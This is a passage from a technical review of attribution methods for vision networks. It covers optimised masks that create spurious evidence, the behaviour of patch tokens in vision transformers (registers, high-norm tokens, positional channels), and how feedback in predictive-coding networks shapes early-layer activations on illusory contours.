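
Results on a blank image are a stronger warning. Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on an entirely black picture, once for each of the 999 ImageNet classes that the network didn't already predict for it. The baseline was the average colour, so the mask could only mix black with grey. The network predicted the requested class in 92.8% of trials for AlexNet, 94.7% for VGG16, 97.1% for ResNet50 and 97.9% for GoogLeNet. The rate was 99.5% for DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and 100% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network.

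The black picture contained no dog for the mask to reveal, so the mask must have drawn a pattern that the network classifies as a dog. This proves that the optimiser can create evidence that was not in the picture. It does not show whether the optimiser also does this on real photographs, where genuine evidence is available.

### Did the same channels do the work?

Zhang and McMillan call it pathway rerouting when a partly restored image produces the right output through features that didn't support the original prediction. Suppose a "dog" score is the sum of two channels, one for dog faces and one for ragged patterns. The original photograph gives them activations of 4 and 0. Restoring pixels in the order one map ranks them brings back the face first, and the partial image also gives 4 and 0. Following another map's ranking brings back specks, and the partial image gives 0.5 and 3.5. Both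 partial images score 4, so insertion rates the maps equally. If we switch off the face channel, the first score falls to 0 and the second only to 3.5.

Their measure ρ applies this idea to a whole insertion curve. Working with the original photograph, they switch off channels in the network's last block of features, each time choosing the channel whose loss lowers the predicted class's probability most, until the probability has halved. They then repeat the insertion test with those channels off:

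ρ = insertion area with the channels off / insertion area with the network intact

A map with a ρ of 0.4 keeps 40% of its score. The selection uses only the original photograph, so the same channels are missing for every method.

On VGG16, ρ was 0.793 for unconstrained EQO and between 0.34 and 0.42 for the other methods. On ResNet50, it was 0.822 for unconstrained EQO and between 0.34 and 0.46 for the others. For comparison, the original photograph keeps just under half of its probability, because channel selection stops at that point. The other methods' partial images therefore depend on the chosen channels at least as much as the photograph does, while most of EQO's score does not come from those channels.

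Switching off the same number of random VGG16 channels left ρ at about 0.995 for every method, so the number of missing channels doesn't explain the drop. The gap also persisted across three VGG16 layers and three stopping points. On bird photographs, unconstrained EQO led the best ordinary method on VGG16 by only 0.778 to 0.738 in insertion, too little to raise suspicion, but its ρ of 0.736 was far above the rest.

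High ρ may also occur because EQO exaggerates minor evidence already in the photograph, pushing the logit so high that the network stays confident even without its main channels. In that case, the score would still overstate how much the original prediction depended on the highlighted pixels, but "rerouting" would be too strong a term.

Zhang and McMillan measured how far the activations in the last block moved from their original values during insertion. On VGG16, the mean squared error was 3.62 for unconstrained EQO and 0.55 with value matching. The cosine similarity, which compares only the pattern of activations, was 0.34 for unconstrained EQO and 0.69 with value matching, so the pattern changed as well as the strength. But Integrated Gradients had an even lower cosine similarity, 0.26, because its partial images don't restore the prediction, so a change in activations is suspicious only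 when the insertion score is high.

### What ClipGrad changes

ClipGrad discourages rerouting while EQO searches for masks. On the backward pass, it zeroes the parts of the gradient that would push an activation further from its value on the original photograph. With value matching, if a unit was at 2.0 on the original and is at 2.5 on the partial image, ClipGrad blocks a push upwards and allows a push downwards. Binary matching only stops the optimiser from raising units that were off on the original. Both versions leave the weights and the forward pass unchanged.

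Both versions cut the black-picture rate to 0.4% or less wherever the researchers tested them, and brought ρ down to about the level of ordinary methods. But they also lowered the insertion score. On ResNet50, it fell from 0.849 to 0.590 with value matching and to 0.626 with binary matching, which had a slightly higher ρ. Both versions still beat every standard method in the ImageNet comparison.

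The value-matching filter scored higher when applied to the early layers of VGG16. Using it only on the first four layers gave an insertion score of 0.550 and a cosine similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.430 and 0.60 when it was used only on layers 16 to 30. This suggests that much of the departure begins in the early layers and spreads forward, so a filter near the output is applied too late to prevent it.

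A third version lets activations rise above their original values but not fall below them, and its results show why one check isn't enough. On VGG16, its ρ was an unremarkable 0.424, but it produced the requested class from a black picture 95.2% of the time. On ResNet50, it did so 0.1% of the time.

The results carried over well to ConvNeXt-Tiny, where ρ was 0.865 without the filter and 0.492 with value matching, but less well to DeiT-Small. For DeiT-Small, the researchers removed patch tokens instead of channels, and unconstrained EQO kept 45% of its score, about the same as two standard methods (46% and 47%). The evidence of rerouting in the transformer therefore comes from the black-picture test and the changed activations.

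Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that ρ can rank methods but has no threshold for certifying that a map is right. Switching channels off also puts the network in an unnatural state, and filling them with average values instead sometimes gave ratios above 1. They tested blank, blurred and single-colour baselines, and think more realistic fills might allow less rerouting.

### Pixels that can produce an output

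*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes insertion as testing whether the restored features reproduce the model's original response. Success shows that those pixels can produce the response when added to a given baseline, but an explanation of the original prediction has to identify the pixels that did produce it when the model ran on the whole photograph.

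The difference is clear in photographs that a model misclassifies. In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each picture into 50 regions and searched for the order of adding them that would raise a chosen class's probability fastest. The standard greedy search adds the most helpful region at each step, and PhaseWin approximates it with about half as many runs of the model. For photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 had misclassified, they also searched for regions that supported the true class. Greedy search raised that class's probability to an average peak of 0.74. On the whole photograph, it must have been below 0.5, because another class scored higher.

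The regions could lead the model to the right answer, but it hadn't given that answer, so they can't explain what it did. On the same photographs, the search also found regions that raised the wrong class to an average peak of 0.89. Gu and colleagues present the true-class regions as underused evidence, which is a sensible use of them and could help someone debug the model.

Papers on search methods like these still rank them mainly by insertion and deletion. On correctly classified photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, greedy search scored 0.824 for insertion, PhaseWin 0.799, RISE 0.636 and the plain gradient 0.440. The search had optimised a combination of insertion and deletion, so a high score partly shows that the optimisation worked. A different measure, μ-fidelity, checks whether the scores of random groups of regions match the drop in output when those regions are removed. The plain gradient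 scored slightly higher on this measure than greedy search, at 0.188 to 0.174.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, search directly for a small set of regions by sampling many sets of a fixed size, keeping the best and sampling more like them. Starting the greedy search from such a set improved the insertion score for CLIP RN101, a convolutional version of CLIP, from 0.668 to 0.685, but worsened the deletion score from 0.046 to 0.072. They call their methods a new state of the art in faithfulness, but these scores don't fully support that claim for CLIP RN101.

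In its most practical result, applying a single mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from one vision-language model and 288 of 300 from another. This is good evidence that the masks can change an answer, but because the original answers were wrong, the masks can't explain how the models reached them.

These searches are probably less likely to create false evidence than unconstrained EQO, because 50 or 64 whole regions leave much less freedom to draw patterns than thousands of separate pixels. Zhang and McMillan's results offer some support for this. Extremal Perturbation, which also optimises a mask but forces it to be smooth, had a ρ of only 0.368 on VGG16 and 0.408 on ResNet50. Running the ρ test on the search methods' rankings would check this more directly than comparing insertion scores again.

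## In a vision transformer, does each patch token still describe its patch?

Each patch token in a vision transformer starts as a description of one square of the image, but from the first block on it can take in information from every other square. An early unit in a convolutional network, by contrast, can depend only on pixels near its own position.

### How self-attention mixes patches

The transformer cuts the image into squares, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each square's pixel values by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, a vector of several hundred numbers. Attention ignores the order of the tokens, so many models add a positional encoding that depends only on the patch's location to each token. They also include a [CLS] token, which starts with the same learned values for every image.

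The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, 24 of them in a "Large" model. Each block has an attention step, followed by a small network (the MLP) that processes every token separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, and the attention step computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a key. For each token, this compares its query with every key, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The block adds that average to the token. Because the weights add up to 1, tokens compete for attention, as *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) points out: more for one patch means less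 for the others.

Suppose an image has two patches of grass and one of a dog, and d is 1. The first grass token is 0.2 and its query is 1. The three keys are 0, 0 and 2, and the values are 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The attention weights are 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the weighted average is 0.83, and adding it to the token gives 1.03. If we repaint the dog as grass, so that its key is 0 and its value is 0.2, the average drops to 0.2 and the token becomes 0.4. The pixels in the first patch are the same in both cases, so 0.63 of the 1.03 was input-driven but not locally driven.

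With ordinary attention, every token's receptive field is the whole image after one block, because the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. How much information a token takes from other patches depends on the trained weights.

### What a heatmap over tokens assumes

A program draws a token map by placing each token's score over the image patch with the same number. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) justifies applying class activation mapping to transformers by stating that patch tokens "preserve spatial correspondence to image regions". *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) makes the same assumption about the visual tokens in vision-language models, because the image encoder starts from a grid of separate patches.

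Each token keeps its patch's position in the grid, but its content may not describe that patch. In the example, a map of "dog" activation would show 1.03 over a patch of grass.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of how researchers apply that method, describes the usual reading of a heatmap as most direct when the chosen layer preserves the identity of the patch tokens. Some of the audited papers don't fully specify which layer or quantity they used, or what they did with the [CLS] token before arranging the scores in a grid, so readers can't judge whether it is reasonable to assume that the patch tokens kept their identity.

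### Background tokens that hold the whole image

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known failure of the assumption. In the largest version of DINOv2, which has 40 layers, about 2% of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These tokens mostly lay in plain background, on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours.

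To find out what the tokens contained, they trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token.

| Predicted from one token | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Patch position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Patch pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Aircraft model (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car model (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

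A token over empty sky could therefore identify an aircraft far better than a typical token, while containing less information about its own patch. Darcet and colleagues propose that large, well-trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. Some ordinary tokens lie on the object, but 65.8% accuracy on a thousand classes from one random ordinary token suggests that many of them also carry information from outside their own patch.

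The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. To remove them, the researchers trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared from all three kinds of model they tried. Classification accuracy barely changed, but an object-finding method that uses DINOv2's features located the object in 55.4% of images, up from 35.3%. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, registers slightly worsened the same method's results.

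*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 but found that several don't generalise. Small models such as OpenCLIP-B also have high-norm tokens. The pattern is different in Swin and PVT, which process the image at several resolutions. PVT's high-norm tokens predicted their own position with 100% accuracy, but predicted the image's class less accurately than ordinary tokens did. The paper also distinguishes high-norm tokens from tokens that receive a lot of attention from [CLS]. In DINOv2-L, the attention map had bright spots where the final tokens had ordinary norms.

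In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the outlier tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten units were consistently very active on the affected patches. They copied these units' highest activations to patches of their choice and set the units to zero everywhere else. The outliers moved to the chosen patches, even when these formed a heart shape. Moving the outliers to an extra token outside the image left accuracy intact and gave cleaner attention maps without retraining.

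In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested what happens to a patch when its token becomes an outlier. Writing a false label on an object can make CLIP misclassify it, and did so on 50.5% of test images. When they moved the outliers onto the writing, the rate dropped to 7.5%, about the same as when the text was painted over. The model had largely lost the text in those patches, although its pixels were still in the image.

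### Patches that read from the [CLS] token

Jiang and colleagues explain where the outliers appear, but not how information about the whole image gets into them. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) argue that much of this information comes from the [CLS] token. [CLS] gathers information from the patches through attention, which also lets the patches take in information from [CLS].

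They studied DINOv2-L, which has 24 blocks, on 100 photographs with outlined objects. They called a background patch "rogue" if it received more attention from [CLS] in the final block than any patch on an object did. Then they followed the rogue patches through the network:

- Around blocks 13 to 15, the rogue patches paid unusually high attention to [CLS], reaching 0.40 at block 15.
- Their norms rose sharply from about block 17.
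- [CLS] began to pay them disproportionate attention around blocks 18 to 20.

The order suggests a cause but doesn't prove one, so the researchers limited how much any patch could read from [CLS]. If A_iC is the attention that patch i pays to [CLS] and Ω is the cap, the new weights are

Ã_iC = min(A_iC, Ω)

Ã_ij = A_ij × (1 − min(A_iC, Ω)) / (1 − A_iC) for every other token j

The second line redistributes the removed attention among the patch's other weights in proportion to their size. If a patch's attention weight on [CLS] is 0.4 and the cap is 0.1, its other weights each grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the total is still 1. The formula does not change [CLS]'s attention to the patches.

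| Cap Ω | Norm, rogue | Norm, object | Norm, other background | [CLS] attention to rogue patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 49 | 0.115 |

The steady fall is strong evidence that reading from [CLS] helps to cause both the high norms and the later attention. It isn't the whole cause in this model, since a norm of 124 is still more than twice the normal level. Because the cap applied to every block at once, the only evidence pointing to blocks 13 to 15 in particular is the timing.

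These norms come from the second-to-last block because in DINOv2-L they drop sharply in the last one. The drop probably explains why Baxevanakis and colleagues, who measured the final output, saw bright spots in the attention map without high norms.

The effect varies between models. In the largest DINOv2, a cap of zero reduced the norm of rogue tokens from 478 to 53, about the same as the norm of ordinary tokens. In OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, it reduced the norm only from 109 to 89, so the high norms there must have mainly other causes.

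### Why repeated reading makes tokens alike

Ma and colleagues also prove a bound for a simplified transformer with only attention and addition. With hᵢ for patch i and h_C for [CLS], each layer computes

hᵢ ← hᵢ + a_iC h_C + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ hⱼ

h_C ← 2h_C

The second line assumes that [CLS] keeps its direction and only grows. Let eᵢ = hᵢ − h_C be the gap between a patch and [CLS]. Subtracting the two lines gives eᵢ ← eᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ eⱼ. If every patch gives [CLS] at least ε of its attention, the weights in that sum total at most 1 − ε, so the largest gap grows by a factor of at most 2 − ε while h_C doubles. The largest gap relative to the length of h_C, written ρ, therefore shrinks:

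ρ(next layer) ≤ (1 − ε/2) × ρ(this layer)

With ε = 0.4, three layers reduce the relative gap to at most 51% of its starting value. With ε = 0.05, the upper bound is still 54% after 24 layers.

The bound shows how reading from [CLS] could erase the differences between tokens. The researchers acknowledge that it can't explain why plain background patches do most of the reading or why their norms explode, because it leaves out the MLPs and treats all patches alike.

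### Repairing a trained model

Ma and colleagues tried three repairs, all of which block patches from reading [CLS] when the model runs. Masking does only that. Surgery also removes directions that the trained weights associate with [CLS]. Using 500 images, the researchers found up to three such directions per attention head in DINOv2-L, stacked them in a matrix D, and changed each patch's value vector z to

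z − αD[Dᵀz]₊

where [ ]₊ keeps only positive numbers and α sets the strength. Fine-tuning retrains the model briefly, with a penalty when a few patches read far more from [CLS] than the rest do.

The table shows how often an object-finding method located the object using the patch tokens, and how well the [CLS] attention map overlapped the object's outline, where 1 is perfect overlap.

| Version | DINOv2-L, located | DINOv2-L, overlap | DINOv2-g, located | DINOv2-g, overlap |
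|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 0.552 | 52.4% | 0.474 |
| Trained with registers | 65.6% | 0.520 | 64.8% | 0.614 |
| Register added afterwards | 64.6% | 0.646 | 62.2% | 0.505 |
| Masking | 61.7% | 0.593 | 62.1% | 0.599 |
| Surgery | 66.3% | 0.613 | 65.3% | 0.683 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7% | 0.648 | not tested | not tested |

The repairs help find objects, but a map that covers the object better isn't necessarily more faithful. None of these scores measures whether a token's own pixels drove it. Information can still pass between patch tokens, so blocking [CLS] closes only one route. Ma and colleagues haven't trained a model from scratch with that route closed.

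### Reading attention maps and token features

In the unmodified DINOv2-L, rogue patches received more than a quarter of the [CLS] token's attention in the final block. Bright spots in an attention map show where [CLS] attended, but the information in these patches' tokens came partly from the rest of the image. Someone checking the model for shortcuts therefore can't conclude from bright spots in the sky that it relies on the sky. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) warns more generally against treating raw attention weights as a measure of importance.

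Better attribution methods don't remove this problem if they stop at a late layer. Gradient × input, applied to the tokens entering block 20, may correctly show that the output depended on a certain background token. To find out which pixels mattered, the user has to continue the attribution back through the first 20 blocks or edit the image.

The same applies to a feature located by the tokens where it is active. Fel and colleagues describe features that are active everywhere except on the object, and interpret them as meaning that the object is present but not at this token. They map both the tokens where such a feature is active and the regions whose removal makes it disappear, but only the second map shows what drives the feature.

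All this evidence concerns middle and late layers. Unusual reading from [CLS] began around block 13 of 24 in DINOv2-L, layer 12 of 40 in the largest DINOv2 and layer 8 of 24 in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. Han and colleagues similarly found that few features in a CLIP transformer were active away from their cause before layer 9. An early token is therefore more likely to describe its own patch, but the architecture doesn't guarantee it. In some models, text injected into the encoder also adds non-local information.

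### Channels that encode position

A token can also carry information that doesn't come from any pixel. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested how well a linear model could predict a patch's coordinates from its output token. They used random noise and microscope images of uniform materials, in which the content gives no clue to position. For each image, they fitted the linear model on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. They scored the predictions with R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average position.

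| Model | Training | R², microscope images | R², noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S+ | No labels | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2-S | No labels | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MAE | No labels | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| ViT | Class labels | 0.07 | −0.05 |

In the DINO and MAE models, some channels were almost pure ramps, with values that rose steadily across the image whatever it showed. Such a channel reflects a learned prior about position, even though its heatmap looks like a response to something on one side of the picture. Setting DINOv2's four most positional channels to zero lowered its R² only to 0.84, so many other channels also carry positional information. Replacing the positional encoding with one based only on distances between patches, then fine-tuning, lowered R² to −0.06.

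How depth affects position information depends on the model's design. DINOv2 adds its positional encoding once, at the start, and its individual channels become less positional in later layers. DINOv3 applies position information in every attention step, and its channels become more positional. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that, in a supervised transformer, a linear model could identify a token's exact position 100% of the time in the first blocks but 8.1% at the last. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) also finds that the grid of positions collapses with depth in a supervised model but persists in DINOv2.

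*Geometry without Position?* (2026) seems to disagree. It reports that position can be recovered from nearly all the transformers it tested, including DeiT, a supervised model that scored only 0.21 in Pawlowsky and colleagues' microscope test. The difference may come from how the researchers fitted their predictors. A predictor fitted on a few dozen patches from one image can miss information that a better-trained one would find. A low R² therefore means that position is hard to read, though it may still be present.

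A token's position also doesn't show whether its content is local, because the token can encode its own coordinates and still get everything else from a distant object. Running the model on blank or noisy images is a practical way to check for positional artefacts. *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026) describes a patch-selection method that took nearly half of its tokens from the left and right edges and showed the same strong bias on images with no features.

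### Starting the attribution partway through

Attribution maps are often noisier when they are traced back to the earliest layers, even if the tokens there are the most local. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) studied DecompX, which splits each token into contributions and follows these forward to the class score. The maps were noisy when DecompX started at the first layers and improved a great deal when it started later.

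The best starting layer is hard to choose, so they add up maps from many. If A is an attribution method, f_l is the part of the network from layer l onwards and x_l is the set of tokens entering it, then for a network with L layers

PLUS = Σ A(f_l)(x_l), for l from 0 to L − 1

SkipPLUS uses the same sum but starts at the middle layer, l = ⌈L/2⌉. On three transformers, including one trained on bone X-rays, DecompX with SkipPLUS did best on nearly all the deletion, insertion and object-overlap tests. For deletion and insertion, the researchers left patches out of the input instead of painting them black, which would have created false edges. Random rankings also did well on insertion because these models are robust to randomly missing patches, so the deletion results are more informative.

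A small example shows what the better map leaves out. Suppose a network has two layers and two patches, each with a value of 1. The first layer sets token 1 to 0.6 × patch 1 + 0.4 × patch 2, and the second computes y = 5 × token 1.

| Gradient × input | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the first layer | 3 | 2 |
| From the second layer (SkipPLUS) | 5 | 0 |
| Sum of both (PLUS) | 8 | 2 |

Only the first row gives the pixels' contributions. SkipPLUS gives patch 2 a score of zero, although removing that patch would lower y by 2. The PLUS scores add up to twice the output.

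Skipping the early layers improves scores on tests that remove real patches, probably because tokens in the middle of these networks still correspond roughly to their patches, while errors build up when a method traces contributions through many layers. *LibraGrad* (2024) offers some support for this. It rebalanced how gradients flow through the network, which raised gradient × input from 60.4 to 76.9 on a faithfulness score where random maps got about 50. That test used MLP-Mixer, a patch-based network without attention, so it is only indirect evidence about transformers. *FocusViT* (2026) goes further than SkipPLUS by choosing the layers adaptively, keeping those it treats as semantically meaningful.

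Noisy maps from the first layers are therefore poor evidence that early features are noisy or unrelated to the image. A clean SkipPLUS map isn't evidence about early features either, because SkipPLUS leaves out the first half of the network. A better way to learn what drives a feature in block 3 is to trace attribution from that feature back through the few blocks before it, then edit the patches with high attribution and measure the feature again.

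## What if feedback or a text prompt changes the early layers?

Deleting the later layers of a feedforward network leaves its early activations unchanged, but it can change them in a network whose later layers send signals back while the model runs. A text prompt can also change early activations if it enters the image encoder. In these models the same pixels can produce different early activations, so the feedback or prompt may be a real cause of what an early-layer heatmap shows.

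### A unit that responds to a missing edge

In the Kanizsa square, four discs each have a quarter cut out, and the cutouts face inwards to mark the corners of a square. Most people see a complete square with sharp edges, although the space between the discs is blank. Feedback in the brain probably contributes to this illusion. *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception* (2025) notes that damage to higher visual areas permanently impairs the perception of illusory contours.

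Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, tested whether feedback would have a similar effect in an artificial network. They used predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and the prediction errors adjust the activations. Their network has three convolutional layers. An ordinary forward pass sets the starting activations, and then each layer n updates repeatedly while the image stays fixed:

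eₙ(t+1) = β[Wᶠeₙ₋₁(t+1)]₊ + λdₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ)eₙ(t) − α∇εₙ₋₁(t)

Here eₙ(t) holds the layer's activations at time step t, e₀ is the image, and [ ]₊ is the ReLU. The four terms are:

- **Feedforward drive**, with weight β, is what the layer below supplies through the forward weights Wᶠ.
- **Feedback**, with weight λ, pulls the layer towards dₙ = [Wᵇeₙ₊₁]₊, the prediction that the layer above makes through a separate set of backward weights.
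- **Memory** keeps part of the layer's previous activation.
- **Error correction**, with weight α, uses εₙ₋₁, the squared error in layer n's own prediction of the layer below. Subtracting its gradient moves eₙ towards values that would predict that layer better.

The usual settings were β = 0.2, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1. The top layer receives no feedback, and the weights stay fixed during the updates.

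An edge unit in the blank gap between two discs has a feedforward drive of 0. If the feedback prediction is held at 1 and the error-correction term is dropped, the unit's activation rises from 0 to 0.1, then to 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, then to 0.219. It settles where e = 0.1 + 0.7e, so e = 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. If λ is 0, the activation stays at 0.

For any constant drive F and prediction d, the unit settles at (βF + λd)/(β + λ), which is two thirds of the drive plus one third of the prediction. A real edge with F = 1 therefore produces 1 if the later layers predict it and 0.67 if they don't. So feedback can weaken the response to something in the image as well as create a response to something that isn't there.

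### The Kanizsa experiment

Pang and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct small natural photographs, then to distinguish real squares from sets of four pac-men facing in random directions. The pictures were 32 × 32 pixels and varied in brightness, size, position and noise. Only the test included pictures with all four pac-men facing inwards, which produce the illusion in people, and control pictures with all four facing outwards. The researchers pretrained the network three times and fine-tuned each pretrained version three separate times, which gave nine networks.

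The table shows the average probability that the networks assigned to "square".

| Network | Real square | Random | All outwards | All inwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, same layers | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Feedforward, more channels | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Feedforward, larger windows | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Predictive coding, step 1 | 0.981 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
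| Predictive coding, step 100 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.478 |

The two enlarged feedforward networks had about as many parameters as the predictive-coding network, so size doesn't explain the difference. But feedback also raised the probability for the outward-facing shapes, which people don't see as a square.

The network might have based its answer on the inward-facing corners without representing any contour between them. To check this, Pang and colleagues took the first layer's reconstruction of the image and compared pixels just inside the expected edges of the square with pixels just outside. In a noise-free original, these pixels have the same brightness. In the reconstruction, the inside was lighter when the discs were dark and darker when they were light, as in human vision. The difference was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5 to 10 times the difference for the control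 pictures. A real square would produce a difference of 0.3 to 0.6. It is safer to say that the network's early activations contain a faint contrast that the image lacks than to conclude, as Pang and colleagues do, that the network really "sees" the illusion.

Removing feedback at test time eliminated the effect in both the classifications and the reconstructions. Removing the feedforward drive after the first pass only weakened it. Removing error correction made the brightness difference much larger, and strengthening it made the difference smaller. This makes sense because error correction pulls the activations back towards the image. Networks trained from the start without one of these components behaved similarly.

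The effect also depended on training with natural photographs. Networks trained only on the shapes treated inward-facing and outward-facing pac-men alike, while those trained only on photographs showed the brightness difference, at least with stronger feedback and no error correction.

Pang and colleagues then added feedback to an 11-layer VGG network that had been trained to classify photographs and had never been trained on the shapes. The brightness difference appeared again with feedback and disappeared without it. Unlike in the small network, the difference faded after some time steps. The researchers had chosen settings that favoured the illusion, so the result shows that feedback can produce it in a deeper network, but not that feedback usually will.

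*Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* also suggests that training matters. Its algorithm adjusts a trained network's activations using the pathways that normally carry gradients during training. With this algorithm, networks trained on objects produced Kanizsa illusions, but networks trained only on faces or scenes did not. *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception* uses a similar approach and reports illusory contours in networks trained only for recognition. In both papers, the backward computation changes the activations, which it does not do in attribution.

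### Ruling out simpler explanations

A response to an illusory contour doesn't prove that feedback caused it. John (2025), in *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, describes research in which feedforward networks linked separate edge fragments into outlines. A unit with a large enough receptive field can link them in a single forward pass. Pang and colleagues have evidence that feedback caused the effect in their network, because the effect vanished when they removed the feedback.

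The effect of the inward-facing corners is harder to rule out. In *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties* (2018), the units of PredNet, an earlier predictive-coding network, responded more strongly on average to illusory figures than to similar control figures. Pang and colleagues object that the units may have responded to the inward-facing corners. The same objection applies to their own classification results, since the outward-facing control has no inward-facing corners.

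Shin, Ogando and colleagues (2025) used a better control in a neuroscience study, *Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference*. They made two pictures with illusory bars, then swapped their lower halves to make two pictures without them. Each segment therefore appeared in one picture with an illusory bar and one without. About 4.3% of the neurons they recorded in an upper layer of the mouse's primary visual cortex responded to one of the illusory bars and to neither recombined picture, so no single segment could explain the response. Repeating Pang and colleagues' experiment with recombined pictures would take little work and would strengthen their case.

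### What a map of the unit can show

To see what an attribution map would show for the edge unit in the gap, suppose a later unit predicts the edge from the four corners:

d = ReLU(0.2(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) + 0.2)

Each c is 1 if that disc faces inwards and 0 otherwise. When all four do, d is 1, with 0.8 from the corners and 0.2 from the bias. The table shows how gradient × input divides the settled activation of 0.33, depending on how far back the computation goes. The last column includes whatever the method leaves in the bias and the unit's memory.

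| Backward pass covers | Four corners | Pixels in the gap | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last time step only | 0.08 | 0 | 0.25 |
| All time steps | 0.27 | 0 | 0.07 |

A map limited to the unit's own position would be blank, because the gap contributes nothing. A backward pass through the last step alone treats the previous activation as a fixed number, so it misses most of the corners' contribution. Only a pass through all the steps gives the corners full credit. That credit is correct, because if all four discs faced outwards, d would fall to 0.2 and the activation would settle at 0.07. The input therefore drives most of the activation, but entirely from outside the unit's own position.

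Neither kind of map isolates the learned prior. The unassigned 0.07 comes from the bias, but the four weights that link corners to an edge are the more important part of the prior. In a network without those weights, the corners would get no credit for the same image. The map shows the product of the corners and the weights, so separating them requires comparing networks with different training, as Pang and colleagues did.

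The map also can't show that the signal travelled through feedback connections, because a feedforward unit that computed the same sum from the same corners would have the same map. Setting λ to 0 and running the model again would tell the two apart.

Feedback also makes the usual receptive-field calculation misleading. In the forward pass of Pang and colleagues' network, a first-layer unit has a receptive field 5 pixels wide, and a third-layer unit has one 29 pixels wide, almost the whole picture. Two updates are enough for the third layer to influence the first, so pixels far outside the 5-pixel window can affect the first-layer unit.

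Some architectures make the top-down contribution easier to measure. In *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex*, Csikor, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) trained a model in which a later stage sends expectations about the context to an earlier one. A separate set of units combines this top-down signal with the output of the feedforward units, which receive no feedback themselves. A researcher could see what the top-down signal added by comparing activations before and after the two are combined, without disabling any part of the model.

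### Attribution through time

There seems to be little published work on attribution in networks whose later layers feed back into earlier ones while processing a still image. Most of the closest work is about video, where recurrent connections carry information from one frame to the next.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2017), in *Excitation Backprop for RNNs*, traced the output of a video classifier back through every time step and into each frame. They tested whether the highest-scoring point in a frame fell on or close to the person performing the action. The hit rate was 61.5%, up from 55.8% when they treated every frame as a separate image. A second version, which subtracted the evidence against the class, scored 39.1%. It highlighted the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. These may be closer to what the classifier used, so a low score on this test doesn't mean a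 map is unfaithful.

This method passes back only positive contributions, so it can lose more information about the later layers with each extra time step. The recurrent part of the model also came after the convolutional layers, so it couldn't change them. The study shows how to trace credit through time but doesn't test whether the method works with feedback to early layers.

Recurrent models can also have a bias towards the most recent inputs. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) proposes changing the network itself to counter this. In the edge unit, each step multiplies an older contribution by 0.7, so less than 3% of it remains after ten steps. This doesn't matter for a still image, because the same pixels feed every step. In a video, a low score for an early frame is correct if that frame has little effect left on the model's output.

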